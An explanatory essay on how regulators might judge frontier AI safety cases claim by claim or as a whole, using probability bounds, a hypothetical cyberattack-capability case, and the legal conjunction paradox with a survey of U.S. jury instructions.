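# Judging an AI safety case claim by claim or as a whole

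## What is a safety case, and what would it mean to set a standard of proof for one?

A safety case is an organised, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, offshore installations and military equipment, often because a regulator will not license the system without one. In recent years researchers, governments and some developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models) have proposed using safety cases to decide whether a developer may release a model.

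Whoever receives a safety case has to decide whether it is good enough. A case for an AI model may rest on dozens of claims, and few of them will be certain. A regulator could hold each claim to a threshold of proof and approve the case if every claim passes. Or it could judge how strongly all the evidence together supports the conclusion. These two methods can give opposite answers on the same evidence. The same problem arises in trials, where legal scholars call it the conjunction paradox.

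### What goes into a safety case

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Until then, safety assurance in industries such as energy and transport had mostly meant following set design rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024), because a company could follow every rule without working out how its own plant might fail. A safety case requires the company to work that out and argue for its system's safety. A record of good practices or a set of test results is not a safety case until someone explains why it shows that the system is safe enough.

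The most widely quoted definition comes from British defence procurement. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), a contractor must supply a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the safety of a system in one particular use and setting. The UK government's AI Security Institute, AISI, quoted the same standard's definition when it took up safety cases for AI in 2024. A safety case therefore holds only within its scope, which for an AI model covers who gets access, with which safeguards, and for how long. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case that allows for one year of expected improvement in the prompts and software tools built around a model. Once improvements exceed that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

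The developer writes the case, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a decision-maker such as a board or a regulator acts on it. Regulators often both review and decide. In Britain the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) makes an adequate safety case a condition of every nuclear site licence. Under ONR's draft *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), the operator owns the case and ONR's inspectors judge whether it is adequate. (ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gave December 2026 as the expected date of the final version.) In defence work the contractor writes the case, but only a designated "accountable person" may judge that the remaining risk is tolerable. Safety engineers expect a case to last from a system's early design to its decommissioning, so a regulator may have to apply its standard to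 the same system several times as the evidence changes.

The conclusion of a safety case is its top claim. The case breaks this into supporting claims that, if all true, together imply the top claim, and backs them with evidence such as test results, expert judgements and incident records. The argument explains why a given piece of evidence bears on a given claim and why the supporting claims are jointly sufficient. Buhl and colleagues accordingly ask the reviewer to check both that the supporting claims would establish the top claim and that the evidence adequately supports each of them. Feakins and colleagues object to one published AI example in which the claim that a model "poses no risk of novel cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. A reviewer then has to guess why those results should establish the claim.

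### An example with five claims

Suppose a developer wants to release a new model, and the top claim of its safety case is that the release will not materially help an unskilled person carry out a damaging cyberattack. The developer supports this claim with five others.

1. The tests cover the kinds of help that matter.
2. The tests drew out the model's full ability.
3. The model scored below the danger line.
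4. A score below the line means that the model gives no material help.
5. Nothing relevant will change during the release period.

The invented case resembles a published template whose top claim is that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses that template. Both cases make an inability argument, that the model is safe because it is not capable enough to do the harm, whatever its safeguards.

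Each of the five claims could be false for a different reason. Claim 1 is false if the tests are puzzles about finding flaws in software, but beginners mostly lack someone to explain how to pick a target and combine ready-made tools. Claim 2 is false if the testers used clumsy prompts or left out tools that real users will connect to the model within a week. Claim 3 looks the safest because it reports a measurement, though a scoring script can have bugs and a small set of tests can give a lucky result. Claim 4 depends on the line being in the right place, which is a matter of expert judgement. Claim 5 is a forecast and may turn out to be wrong.

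If all five claims are true, so is the top claim, but the top claim can also be true when one of the five is false. For example, the tests might have missed something important, and the model might still be useless to a would-be attacker for reasons that nobody examined. A false supporting claim takes away the developer's reason for believing the top claim, even when the top claim is true.

### Burden and standard of proof

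Lawyers distinguish the burden of proof, which determines who must prove a claim and so who loses if the proof falls short, from the standard of proof, which determines how strong the proof must be. CACI's *Obligation to Prove* (2003), from California's model civil jury instructions, reflects this distinction. The judge must tell the jury both which party carries the burden on each issue and what degree of proof that party needs.

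In a safety case, the burden of proof falls fairly clearly on the developer. Buhl and colleagues assume that a system is unsafe until someone gives convincing arguments that it is safe. It is much less clear how convincing those arguments must be.

American courts use three standards of proof, and the model jury instructions of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, define each one. A preponderance of the evidence, the usual standard in civil suits over money, means that a claim is "more probably true than not true" (*1.6 Burden of Proof*). Clear and convincing evidence, which courts require in some fraud and deportation cases, must leave the jury with a firm belief that the claim is highly probable (*1.7 Burden of Proof*). Proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the criminal standard, must leave jurors "firmly convinced" of guilt but need not remove all possible doubt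 (*6.5 Reasonable Doubt*). Only preponderance translates readily into a number, a probability above 50%.

In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a standard of proof divides the risk of error between the two sides. Under preponderance the parties share that risk about equally, while in a criminal trial society takes on nearly all of it. Frank Addington's mother had asked a Texas court to commit him indefinitely to a state mental hospital, and the justices had to decide how strong the state's proof must be. They found preponderance too weak, because someone who could lose his liberty should not have to bear an equal share of the risk. They chose clear and convincing evidence over the criminal standard because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never be able to prove its case beyond a reasonable doubt, and people who needed treatment would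 go without it.

The same reasoning applies to a safety case, up to a point. A regulator can err by approving a dangerous system or by refusing a safe one, and its standard of proof divides the risk of these errors between the public and the developer. But uncertainty need not lower the standard as it did in *Addington*. AISI wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet build a full safety case for models significantly more advanced than those of the time. That could be a reason to ask for less proof, or equally a reason not to release such models, since the developer has the burden of proof and cannot meet it.

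### Each claim or the whole case

The questions put to the jury at Addington's trial bear directly on how a regulator should apply its standard. The judge asked whether Addington was mentally ill, and whether he required hospitalization for his own welfare or to protect others. The jury had to answer each question on "clear, unequivocal and convincing evidence". It answered yes to both, and the court committed him. The judge did not ask how sure the jurors were that both things were true together.

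That is an element-wise standard, after the "elements" that a party has to prove in a lawsuit. Applied to a safety case, it is a rule on which the regulator accepts the case when each supporting claim reaches a threshold. A whole-case standard, which some writers call holistic, is a rule on which the regulator applies the standard of proof to the top claim, in the light of all the evidence. Where the standard takes the form of a probability, the difference is easy to write down. Let *E* stand for all the evidence, *C*₁ to *C*ₙ for the supporting claims, *T* for the top claim and *t* for the threshold:

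- element-wise: P(*C*ᵢ | *E*) ≥ *t* for every *i* from 1 to *n*
- whole-case: P(*T* | *E*) ≥ *t*

P(*T* | *E*) is the probability of the top claim given the evidence. Under both rules, the reviewer may use everything in the file, and even under the whole-case standard will normally work through the claims one at a time. The rules differ in what must meet the threshold.

People who want "every claim proved" may mean that proving every claim is sufficient for approval. In the cyberattack example, the regulator would then approve the release once all five claims reached the threshold, without a further test. Or they may mean only that proving every claim is necessary. The regulator would then reject a case if any claim fell below the threshold, but a case whose claims all reached it would still have to pass a further test, which could be a whole-case standard. So a regulator has to choose between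 the element-wise and the whole-case standard only if proving every claim is meant to be sufficient.

Existing rules already cover both the individual claims and the argument as a whole. The UK Ministry of Defence tells contractors to record evidence that each safety requirement has been met, and to justify any shortfall. It also tells them to provide diverse evidence, so that an error in one piece does not compromise the overall argument. Neither instruction sets the level of confidence required in the conclusion.

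The whole-case standard also comes in two forms. The regulator may ask for a probability, as in the formula above, and approve if the top claim is probable enough. Or it may compare explanations of the evidence, without putting a figure on the top claim, and approve only if the safe explanation beats every serious rival by a wide enough margin. A rival explains the same evidence but implies that the top claim is false. In the cyberattack example, the evidence includes a low test score. The safe explanation is that the model lacks the ability, and a rival is that the model has the ability but the testers failed to draw it out. The rival would look weaker if a second team with better tools and more time got the same low score. Some legal scholars, called explanationists, hold that proof in court also works by comparing explanations.

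### A probability inside a claim, and confidence in the claim

Safety cases often contain probabilities that are unrelated to the standard of proof. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a top claim that the AI system has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. That figure is part of the developer's claim, not a measure of how sure anyone should be that the claim is true. In their sketch, the developer states its confidence separately, for each claim and for the conclusion.

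Barrett and colleagues explain the difference with a weather forecast. A forecaster predicts sun for tomorrow. Such predictions have come true 19 times out of 20, so one can be 95% confident in the forecast. The 95% describes the forecaster's method and reasons. One could have the same confidence in a forecast that itself contained a probability, such as a 30% chance of rain.

Confusing the two numbers can lead a regulator to badly underestimate the risk. Suppose a regulator is 95% confident that the yearly chance of disaster is below 1 in 10 million, and suppose the true chance is 1 in 1,000 if the developer's analysis is wrong. The overall chance is then about 5% of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000 a year, which is 500 times the limit in the claim. Nearly all of the danger comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong. Making the limit stricter would not reduce that possibility, and might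 make matters worse. As Barrett and colleagues point out, a developer can choose between a very strong claim, in which people will have less confidence, and a weaker one that it can support better.

Regulators tend to be more exact about the risk they will accept than about the confidence they require. In its draft principles, ONR treats it as unacceptable for a site to have a yearly chance above 1 in 100,000 of accidents that kill 100 or more people. It puts no figure on confidence. It asks for "the required level of confidence in the safety claims", and where a large or early release of radioactive material is physically possible, it asks the operator to show "with a high degree of confidence" that such a release is extremely unlikely. Some industries have engineering standards that tie the amount of assurance work to the level of risk, as ISO 26262 does for the electronics in cars. Barrett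 and colleagues found no such standard for frontier AI in early 2025, which left each developer to decide for itself how much assurance work was enough.

The standards of proof discussed here concern confidence. In the cyberattack example, suppose a careful reviewer has examined the tests, scores and forecasts and is 95% certain of each of the five claims. The regulator's threshold is 95%, so every claim passes. If that is sufficient, the developer may release the model. How certain can the regulator be that the model will not materially help an unskilled person carry out a damaging cyberattack?

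## How much doubt can remain when every claim passes?

Five claims that each pass at 95% guarantee the regulator only 75% certainty about the release. The doubt could be as high as 25%, five times the 5% that the regulator had in mind when it set the threshold.

### The limits for five claims

The doubt about a claim is one minus its probability, so each of the five claims has a doubt of 0.05. Out of 100 situations that are equally likely on the evidence, each claim is false in five. If all five claims are false in the same five situations, the other 95 contain no false claim. If no two claims are ever false together, 25 situations contain a false claim and 75 do not. Every other arrangement leaves between 75 and 95 situations with no false claim.

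The same reasoning works for any number of claims and any probabilities. Write *d*ᵢ for the doubt about claim *C*ᵢ, so that *d*ᵢ = 1 − P(*C*ᵢ | *E*). Then:

- upper limit: P(all *n* claims | *E*) ≤ the smallest P(*C*ᵢ | *E*)
- lower limit: P(all *n* claims | *E*) ≥ 1 − (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ)

The upper limit holds because the claims cannot all be true in a situation where the weakest one is false. The lower limit is 1 minus the sum of the doubts, or 0 if the sum is more than 1. Adding the doubts counts every situation with a false claim at least once and those with several false claims more than once, so the sum may overstate the chance that some claim is false but cannot understate it. Neither argument assumes anything about how the claims are related.

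If five claims each have a 0.95 probability of being true and are independent, meaning that learning whether some are true would not change the probability of the others, the probability that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or about 0.774. Real claims are seldom independent. A careless team may both choose the wrong tests and prompt the model badly, so that claims 1 and 2 of the cyberattack example fail together, which would raise the probability that all five are true above 0.774. A tight budget could lower it, if a team that spends its time covering many kinds of attack has little left for drawing out the model's full ability on each.

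These limits apply to the probability that all five supporting claims are true. The lower limit also applies to the top claim, since the five together imply it, but the upper limit does not, because the model might be harmless even if the developer's argument is wrong. Suppose the claims are independent, and the regulator thinks that a model of this kind has an 80% chance of being harmless even if the argument fails. The probability of the top claim is then 0.774 + 0.8 × 0.226, or about 0.955, above the threshold. But that 80% comes from outside the five claims. If the developer has the burden of proof, it should have to include the grounds for the 80% in the safety case, where a reviewer can examine them.

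The lower limit is an old result in logic that applies to any argument whose premises guarantee its conclusion. The philosopher Ernest Adams made it the basis of a logic for uncertain premises. He called the probability that a statement is false its uncertainty, which here means the same as doubt. In 1975 Adams and Levine stated that the uncertainty of the conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) says that Patrick Suppes had established this in 1966, and that the limit cannot be improved without further information. If the premises are consistent and the conclusion needs every one of them, some assignment of probabilities makes the conclusion's uncertainty equal to that sum.

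Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox is an extreme case. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, the claim that any given ticket will lose is 99.9% certain, yet the claim that all of them will lose is certainly false. Because two tickets cannot both win, the 0.1% doubts about each ticket don't overlap, and they add up to 100%.

### Longer arguments

The number of claims matters as much as the certainty of each.

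| Number of claims | Certainty of each | Lowest probability that all are true | If independent | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.774 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.358 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.366 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.951 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.9995 | 0.95 | 0.951 | 0.9995 |

With twenty claims, a 95% threshold for each guarantees nothing about the whole. A hundred claims is realistic for a safety case. *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) counts the parts of six published cases, including one for a ventilator and one for CERN's Large Hadron Collider. The six averaged 144 claims and 110 pieces of evidence. The evidence count is probably the better guide to the number of separate doubts, because a claim soundly inferred from other claims adds no doubt beyond theirs.

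The lower two rows of the table come from running the calculation backwards. To guarantee a probability *t* that *n* equally certain claims are all true, each claim needs a probability of at least 1 − (1 − *t*)/*n*. Five claims need 0.99 each to guarantee 0.95 overall, and 100 claims need 0.9995 each. Knowing that the claims are independent hardly lowers the requirement (from 0.99 to 0.9898 for five claims), because independent claims are rarely false together when the doubt about each is small.

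Barrett and colleagues tried this arithmetic on part of a safety case for an AI model. The claim was that the developer would detect any new type of cyberattack and take the model offline within seven days. Three claims supported it:

- monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day;
- the developer updates its safety case within five days of detecting the attack;
- the developer takes the model offline within one day of the safety case's top claim becoming false.

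Each of the three depended on a piece of evidence and on a side-claim, a condition that must hold for the evidence to count. For example, a drill of the shutdown procedure counts only if it resembles real conditions. One more side-claim, that the three steps follow each other without delay, brought the total to seven components.

For illustration, Barrett and colleagues assumed that the evidence made the three claims 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 probable, and assigned probabilities to the side-claims too. They combined these figures using two calculations from Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases. The product method multiplies all the probabilities, which gave about 0.2. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts (1 minus each probability) and subtracts the total from 1. The doubts came to more than 1, so the result was 0. This is a lower limit, so it means only that the figures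 guarantee nothing, not that the developer is certain to act too late.

They next calculated that each of the seven components would have to be about 99.3% certain for the overall certainty to reach 95% (0.99286 by adding the doubts, 0.99270 by multiplying the probabilities). They thought it would be extremely difficult to reach that level for any of the claims, and a complete safety case has many more than seven components. Someone who is 99.3% certain of each claim in a long series should be wrong about once in 140 claims. Few people have made enough comparable forecasts about AI to show that they are that reliable.

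The sum of doubts is an upper limit on the total doubt, whether or not the claims are independent. Barrett and colleagues say that both calculations assume independence, but only the product does. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for the method, allowed the product on that condition. If two independent claims each have a doubt of 0.1, the doubts add up to 0.2, but the chance that at least one claim is false is 0.19, because the sum counts twice the 1% of cases in which both are false. The sum is exact only when no two claims can be false together, as in the lottery. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) lists the sum of doubts as making "no dependency assumptions". A regulator that accepted Barrett and colleagues' statement might reject the sum of doubts whenever claims depend on the same staff or budget, which is when it needs a limit that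 doesn't assume independence.

Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, also found that the product is a better fit for this example than it first appears. The developer has five days to update its safety case *after detecting the attack*, so the figure for that claim already assumes that detection has worked. The figure for taking the model offline likewise assumes that the two earlier steps have worked. For probabilities of this conditional kind, multiplying is correct whether or not the claims are independent:

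P(*A* and *B* and *C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) × P(*C* given *A* and *B*)

A regulator could get a single figure instead of a range by asking how certain each claim is if the ones before it are true. In the cyberattack example, if the answer is 95% for each of the five claims, the probability that all five are true is 77.4%.

Barrett and colleagues point out that, in both calculations, adding any claim that is at all doubtful lowers the total, so the more thorough of two safety cases tends to get the lower figure. The lower figure is often more accurate. A developer that leaves out claim 5, the forecast that nothing relevant will change, gets a higher figure only because the calculation omits that doubt. But the effect is a real problem when a developer breaks one large step into several small ones. Each small step should be more certain than the large one was, so a reviewer who gives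 every step 95% out of habit will mark the careful developer down. Bloomfield and Rushby earlier suggested raising the figures by hand to allow for this. They no longer recommend either calculation for general use, because both give a very low figure for the top claim almost regardless of how the argument is built.

### When one line of argument would be enough

So far every claim has been necessary to the argument. Sometimes a developer has two separate arguments, each sufficient on its own. It might argue that its model is not capable enough to help a beginner carry out a cyberattack, and also that its monitoring would cut off any beginner who tried. Suppose the regulator is 90% certain of each argument and the two are independent. The case then fails only if both arguments fail, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, so the regulator can be 99% certain of the top claim.

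A regulator that requires 0.95 for every claim has to reject this case, because both lines fall short. It would approve the case with five necessary claims at 0.95, which is weaker because the probability that all five are true is only 0.774 if they are independent.

The developer could avoid this by submitting a single claim that at least one of its two lines holds. That claim is 99% certain and passes. But to arrive at the 99%, the reviewer has to make a small whole-case judgement, considering the two lines together, including how likely they are to fail at the same time.

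How far the doubts overlap matters in both kinds of argument, but in opposite directions. Here are the results for two claims that are each 0.9 certain:

| How the doubts overlap | Both claims necessary | Either claim sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Never false together | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Always false together | 0.90 | 0.90 |

When both claims are necessary, the argument fails if either is false, so overlap reduces the number of situations in which it fails. When either claim is sufficient, the argument fails only if both are false, so overlap increases that number. Wrongly assuming independence can also cause a much larger error in the second case. A regulator that does so when both claims are necessary will estimate the doubt at 0.19 when it is between 0.10 and 0.20. When either is sufficient, it may estimate the doubt at 0.01 when it is 0.10.

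Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, warn against going straight from two 90% arguments to 99% confidence. They modelled two arguments for the claim that a piece of safety software fails less than once in 1,000 demands. One was a long series of test runs without a failure, and the other was formal verification, a logical check that the software meets its specification. A mistake in the specification can undermine both arguments, because the test oracle, the engineers' means of telling whether the software did the right thing, is then more likely to be wrong too.

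Under one set of assumptions, each line of evidence on its own left a doubt of 0.12. If the two lines were independent, using both would reduce the doubt to 0.014, the product of the two doubts. The model, which allowed for the connection between specification and oracle, gave 0.045. This is about three times the figure for independence, but still nearly two-thirds less than the doubt left by one line. Under other assumptions, the second line helped less. In one case the doubt was 0.12 with verification alone, 0.074 with testing alone and 0.062 with both, so verification added little to testing.

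Littlewood and Wright even found cases in which good news made the claim less probable. In one, successful testing alone made it 99.96% probable, and a successful verification then reduced this to 96.7%. In their model, any system, however bad, passes verification against a wrong specification. Passing was therefore some evidence that the specification was wrong, and it raised the probability of that from about 0.04% to 3.7%. Littlewood and Wright say that some of the figures in this example look unrealistic, and they leave open whether real experts' beliefs would ever produce such a result.

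AI developers could easily run into the milder problem of shared doubt. Suppose a developer claims that its model lacks a dangerous ability, and supports this with automated tests and a trial in which beginners attempt an attack with the model's help. If the same team set up the model for both and failed to draw out its full ability, both results will be falsely reassuring.

A second result from Adams limits the doubt about the conclusion even when the regulator knows nothing about the overlap. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, it gives less weight to premises that have substitutes. The doubt about a premise counts in full if the conclusion depends on that premise, and counts by half if either of two premises would be enough. If two lines of argument are each sufficient on their own and each has a doubt of 0.1, the doubt about the conclusion is therefore at most 0.05 +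 0.05, or 0.1. If the argument also needs a further claim with a doubt of 0.01, the limit rises to 0.11. So the regulator can rely on 0.90 for the two lines without knowing how they are related. To claim more than that, the developer should have to argue, as a separate claim, that the lines are unlikely to fail together.

Bloomfield and Rushby treat the independence of two methods as a side-claim. In their example, engineers are 95% sure from testing, and 90% sure from an automatic analysis of the code, that a program contains no unreachable code. If the two methods are independent, the combined figure is 99.5%. If the engineers are only 90% confident that the methods are diverse and independent, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get 89.5%. This seems too low, at least if only independence is in doubt. The engineers' 95% confidence from testing already allows for any flaw the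 two methods share, so adding the second method should not lower their confidence below 95%.

The right calculation therefore depends on how the claims in an argument are connected. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, three claims at 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80 can give a result as low as 0.55, if all three are necessary and their doubts never overlap, or as high as 0.997, if any one is sufficient and they are independent. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* that a widely used notation for safety case diagrams leaves it to expert judgement whether claims are all necessary or are alternatives. Their proposed method requires the assessor to decide this for every step, and also to decide whether several sources supporting the same claim are independent, whereas a regulator that only checks each claim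 against a threshold doesn't have to decide either.

### Splitting a claim

Whether an argument passes the element-wise standard also depends on how the developer divides it into claims. Suppose the threshold is 0.94, and the regulator gives a probability of 0.90 to claim 2, that the tests drew out the model's full ability. The claim fails, so the developer replaces it with two claims, that the testers' prompts were good enough and that the testers gave the model all the tools it needed. If these are independent and the regulator is equally certain of both, each has a probability of about 0.949, because 0.949 × 0.949 is about 0.90. Both claims now pass, although the developer has run no new tests and the regulator is as unsure as it was before.

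A developer can make almost any claim pass by splitting it into enough parts. If a claim has a probability of 0.5 and the developer divides it into 14 equally certain, independent parts, each part meets a threshold of 0.95. Merging can instead make passing claims fail. The five claims in the cyberattack example each pass at 0.95, but if they are independent and the developer states them as one claim, its probability is 0.774, which is below the threshold.

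There are good reasons to split claims, so a regulator cannot simply forbid it. Reviewers find mistakes more easily in small, explicit steps, and a claim such as "the tests drew out the model's full ability" is hard to assess until someone has listed what it involves. The regulator could instead prescribe a list of claims that every safety case must prove. It would then have to decide for itself how much each claim should cover, and revise the list whenever a new kind of model needed a new kind of argument.

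The problem disappears if the regulator looks at the total doubt. However the developer divides a claim, the doubts about the parts add up to at least the doubt about the original. In the example, the doubts about the two halves are about 0.051 each and add up to 0.102, slightly more than the original 0.10. Under a whole-case standard, the developer gains nothing by splitting claims, because the probability of the top claim is the same whether the argument has five steps or fifty.

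## What is the conjunction paradox, and what do courts require?

The same arithmetic applies in court when a plaintiff has to prove several things. In a typical negligence suit, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant was careless, that the carelessness caused an accident, and that the plaintiff suffered damage. Suppose these three elements are independent and the jury gives each a probability of 0.6. Each element then meets the preponderance standard, which requires it to be more likely true than not. But the probability that all three are true is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.216.

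Legal scholars disagree about who should win. The debate took off with *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), by the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, although Laurence Tribe had raised the problem in 1971. It comes from three rules that each look reasonable:

- **Each-element condition:** a claimant who proves each element to the required standard wins.
- **Whole-claim condition:** a claimant wins only if the whole claim meets that standard.
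- **Product rule:** the probability that several independent elements are all true is the product of their probabilities.

In the negligence suit, the plaintiff wins under the each-element condition but loses under the whole-claim condition because the product is below one half. No verdict satisfies all three rules. Scholars call this the conjunction paradox, after the logical term for joining statements with "and".

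A standard of proof is meant to limit the number of wrong verdicts and to share the risk of error between the parties. Allen and Lively explain in *Burdens of Persuasion in Civil Cases* (2004) that the each-element condition can defeat both purposes. (Later writers cite Lively as Jehl.) Take 1,000 suits like this one, and suppose the juries' probabilities are accurate. About 216 of the plaintiffs deserve to win. If all 1,000 win, the courts make 784 mistakes, all against defendants, compared with 216 mistakes if all 1,000 lose. The each-element condition also becomes harder on defendants as the law adds elements, although an extra element should make a claim harder to win.

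Few lawsuits avoid the problem by involving only one element. Allen and Lively reviewed every case that *Jury Verdicts Weekly* reported from January to March 1996, and found that at most 8% could have done so. They add that the parties may formally contest several elements while really arguing about a narrow range of facts. That makes the paradox less serious. For example, if two elements have a probability of 0.99 and the third has 0.6, the whole claim has a probability of about 0.59, and the plaintiff wins under either condition.

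### Which rule to give up

Cohen gave up the product rule. He argued that ordinary probability suits recurring events but not the unique past events that courts reconstruct, and he proposed a different kind of probability for trials.

The legal scholar Charles Nesson dropped the whole-claim condition. In 1985 he argued that courts want their verdicts to stand as statements about what happened, because such verdicts deter wrongdoing better than statements about odds. Once jurors find an element probable, he thought, they should treat it as established and go on to the next. This is the plainest defence of an element-wise standard in the legal debate, but it would let a plaintiff with two independent elements, each with a probability of 0.6, collect damages on a claim with a probability of 0.36. Kevin Clermont, another evidence scholar, called that result unfair and inefficient.

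Saul Levmore defended the courts' practice in another way. If every juror independently thinks an element 0.6 probable, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, their agreement makes the element much more probable than 0.6. The product of several such probabilities could then be close to 1. Allen and Lively object that this reasoning works only if jurors don't influence one another, and that a single judge decides many trials. A regulator relying on agreement among reviewers would have a similar problem, since the reviewers would usually read the same file and discuss it.

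In 1986 Dale Nance proposed a smaller change, which Schwartz and Sober (2017), in *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings*, developed at length. They break the paradox into five assumptions:

1. A legal claim is a conjunction of elements.
2. The jury can give each element a probability.
3. The probability of the claim is the product of those probabilities.
4. Proving each element to the standard is necessary *and sufficient* for the claimant to win.
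5. The claimant wins if the whole claim meets the standard, and otherwise loses.

Schwartz and Sober accept the whole-claim condition and the first three assumptions, which they treat as ordinary probability applied to lawsuits, though they correct the third to allow for elements that are not independent. Deleting the words "and sufficient" from the fourth assumption removes the conflict. A claimant who fails on any one element then loses, and a claimant who proves every element may still lose because the whole claim is too doubtful. Logic and probability theory don't require the deleted words, so the only reason to keep them would be that the law requires them.

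Many scholars have resisted this answer, partly because it seems hard on plaintiffs. A plaintiff with four elements to prove would need an average probability of about 0.84 on each to bring the whole claim above one half. Cohen thought it unfair to demand that much from someone who had already shown every element to be probable. Schwartz and Sober dismiss the complaint as a mathematical mistake, because a conjunction can be more likely true than not only if its parts are more certain than that. Their arithmetic is right, but whether courts should compensate more plaintiffs on weaker claims is a policy question, and Schwartz and Sober concede that they do not know the answer.

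### Elements that depend on one another

The figure of 0.216 depends on assuming independence, and that assumption has led to error in court. In 1964 the police arrested Janet and Malcolm Collins for a robbery in Los Angeles because they matched a description of the robbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) recounts that the prosecutor asked a mathematician to multiply the supposed frequencies of six features, including a beard (1 man in 10) and a mustache (1 in 4). The result was 1 in 12 million, and the jury convicted. The Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction in 1968, partly because men with beards often have mustaches too. If every bearded man had a mustache, 1 man in 10 would have both, instead of the 1 in 40 that multiplying gives.

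Schwartz and Sober argue that the elements of most lawsuits also tend to be true together. Carelessness makes injury more likely, and an injury makes it at least slightly more likely that someone was careless. The correct way to combine the elements is to multiply conditional probabilities, as in the example of taking a model offline after an attack. If the probability of fault given causation is 0.95, causation needs a probability of only about 0.527 for their joint probability to exceed 0.5. The joint probability of three elements at 0.6 each could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6, depending on how they are related.

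Some elements contain others. A defendant's carelessness cannot have caused the plaintiff's injury unless the defendant was careless and the plaintiff was injured. If a juror gives that full statement a probability of 0.6, the whole claim also has a probability of 0.6, so the each-element and whole-claim conditions cannot conflict. But a juror may instead take the carelessness as given and ask only whether it would have caused the injury. Then 0.6 is a conditional probability, and the juror would still have to multiply to get the probability of the whole claim. Written instructions rarely make clear which question a juror should answer.

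Dependence can also work against the claimant. A model federal instruction on fraud, which Allen and Lively quote, lists six elements. One is that the defendant knew the statement was false or was reckless about its truth, and another is that the plaintiff used ordinary prudence in relying on it. A wilder lie makes it easier to believe that the defendant knew, but harder to believe that a prudent person would have trusted it. Schwartz and Sober expect the conditional probabilities to be higher than the unconditional ones, which is probably true of most claims but not all.

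Even when the elements depend on each other, the whole claim is as probable as its least probable element only if that element guarantees all the others. Otherwise, the others could be false even if that element is true, so the whole claim is less probable than any of its parts.

### Elements as a check

If proving each element is not enough, judges need another reason to list the elements, and Schwartz and Sober give two. First, a list ensures that the plaintiff's story contains everything the law requires. A believable account of careless driving, for example, is not a negligence claim if nobody was hurt. Second, a list gives the jury a quick test. A story cannot be more probable than any fact it includes, so the jury can reject the claim as soon as one element falls below the standard of proof, without multiplying probabilities.

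They call this an "entailment check". It can show that a claim fails but not that it succeeds. Every element must meet its standard, but a verdict requires more than that.

The check also applies to safety cases, with one difference. A negligence claim is false if any element is false, but the top claim of a safety case can be true even if a supporting claim is false. A supporting claim below the floor therefore shows that the developer's argument is too weak, not that the model is dangerous. A regulator could still refuse approval on that ground, because the developer has the burden of proof.

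### What judges tell juries

Whether American law treats proof of each element as sufficient depends largely on what judges tell juries. Schwartz and Sober collected the model jury instructions they could find online from 55 jurisdictions (47 states, counting the District of Columbia as one, and eight federal circuits). Some jurisdictions had only civil or only criminal instructions available, so they had 47 civil sets and 45 criminal sets. In each set, they read the general instruction on the burden of proof and a sample of the instructions for particular claims or crimes. They needed both because a judge may first tell the jury to apply the standard to "the claim" and later tell it to base its verdict on the elements.

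They sorted the sets into six patterns:

| What the instructions say | Civil | Criminal |
|---|---|---|
| Proving each element is enough, and the whole claim must also meet the standard | 1 | 9 |
| Proving each element is enough, with no mention of the whole claim | 10 | 6 |
| Each element is necessary, and the whole claim must meet the standard | 18 | 21 |
| The elements appear to count together, often as "all" of them | 5 | 4 |
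| Each element is necessary, with nothing about what is enough | 9 | 1 |
| The instructions describe the claim as a whole, without applying the standard to separate elements | 4 | 4 |

Only the first two patterns reproduce the paradox, and they account for 11 of the 47 civil sets and 15 of the 45 criminal ones. The clearest example is the District of Columbia's civil instructions, which require the plaintiff to prove the claim by a preponderance and then add, "If [Plaintiff] proves each element, your verdict must be for [Plaintiff]." At the other extreme, Ohio's negligence instruction puts carelessness and causation into a single sentence that the plaintiff must prove.

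The problem is more common in criminal trials, where society is supposed to bear nearly all the risk of error. Idaho's model instruction for first-degree murder has five elements, and jurors who find each of them true beyond a reasonable doubt "must" convict. If that standard meant 95% and the elements were independent, the probability of guilt could be as low as 77.4%, the same figure as for the top claim's supporting argument in the cyberattack example. Schwartz and Sober wonder whether such instructions help prosecutors, but they know of no study that has tested this. They suggest comparing verdicts between states with different instructions.

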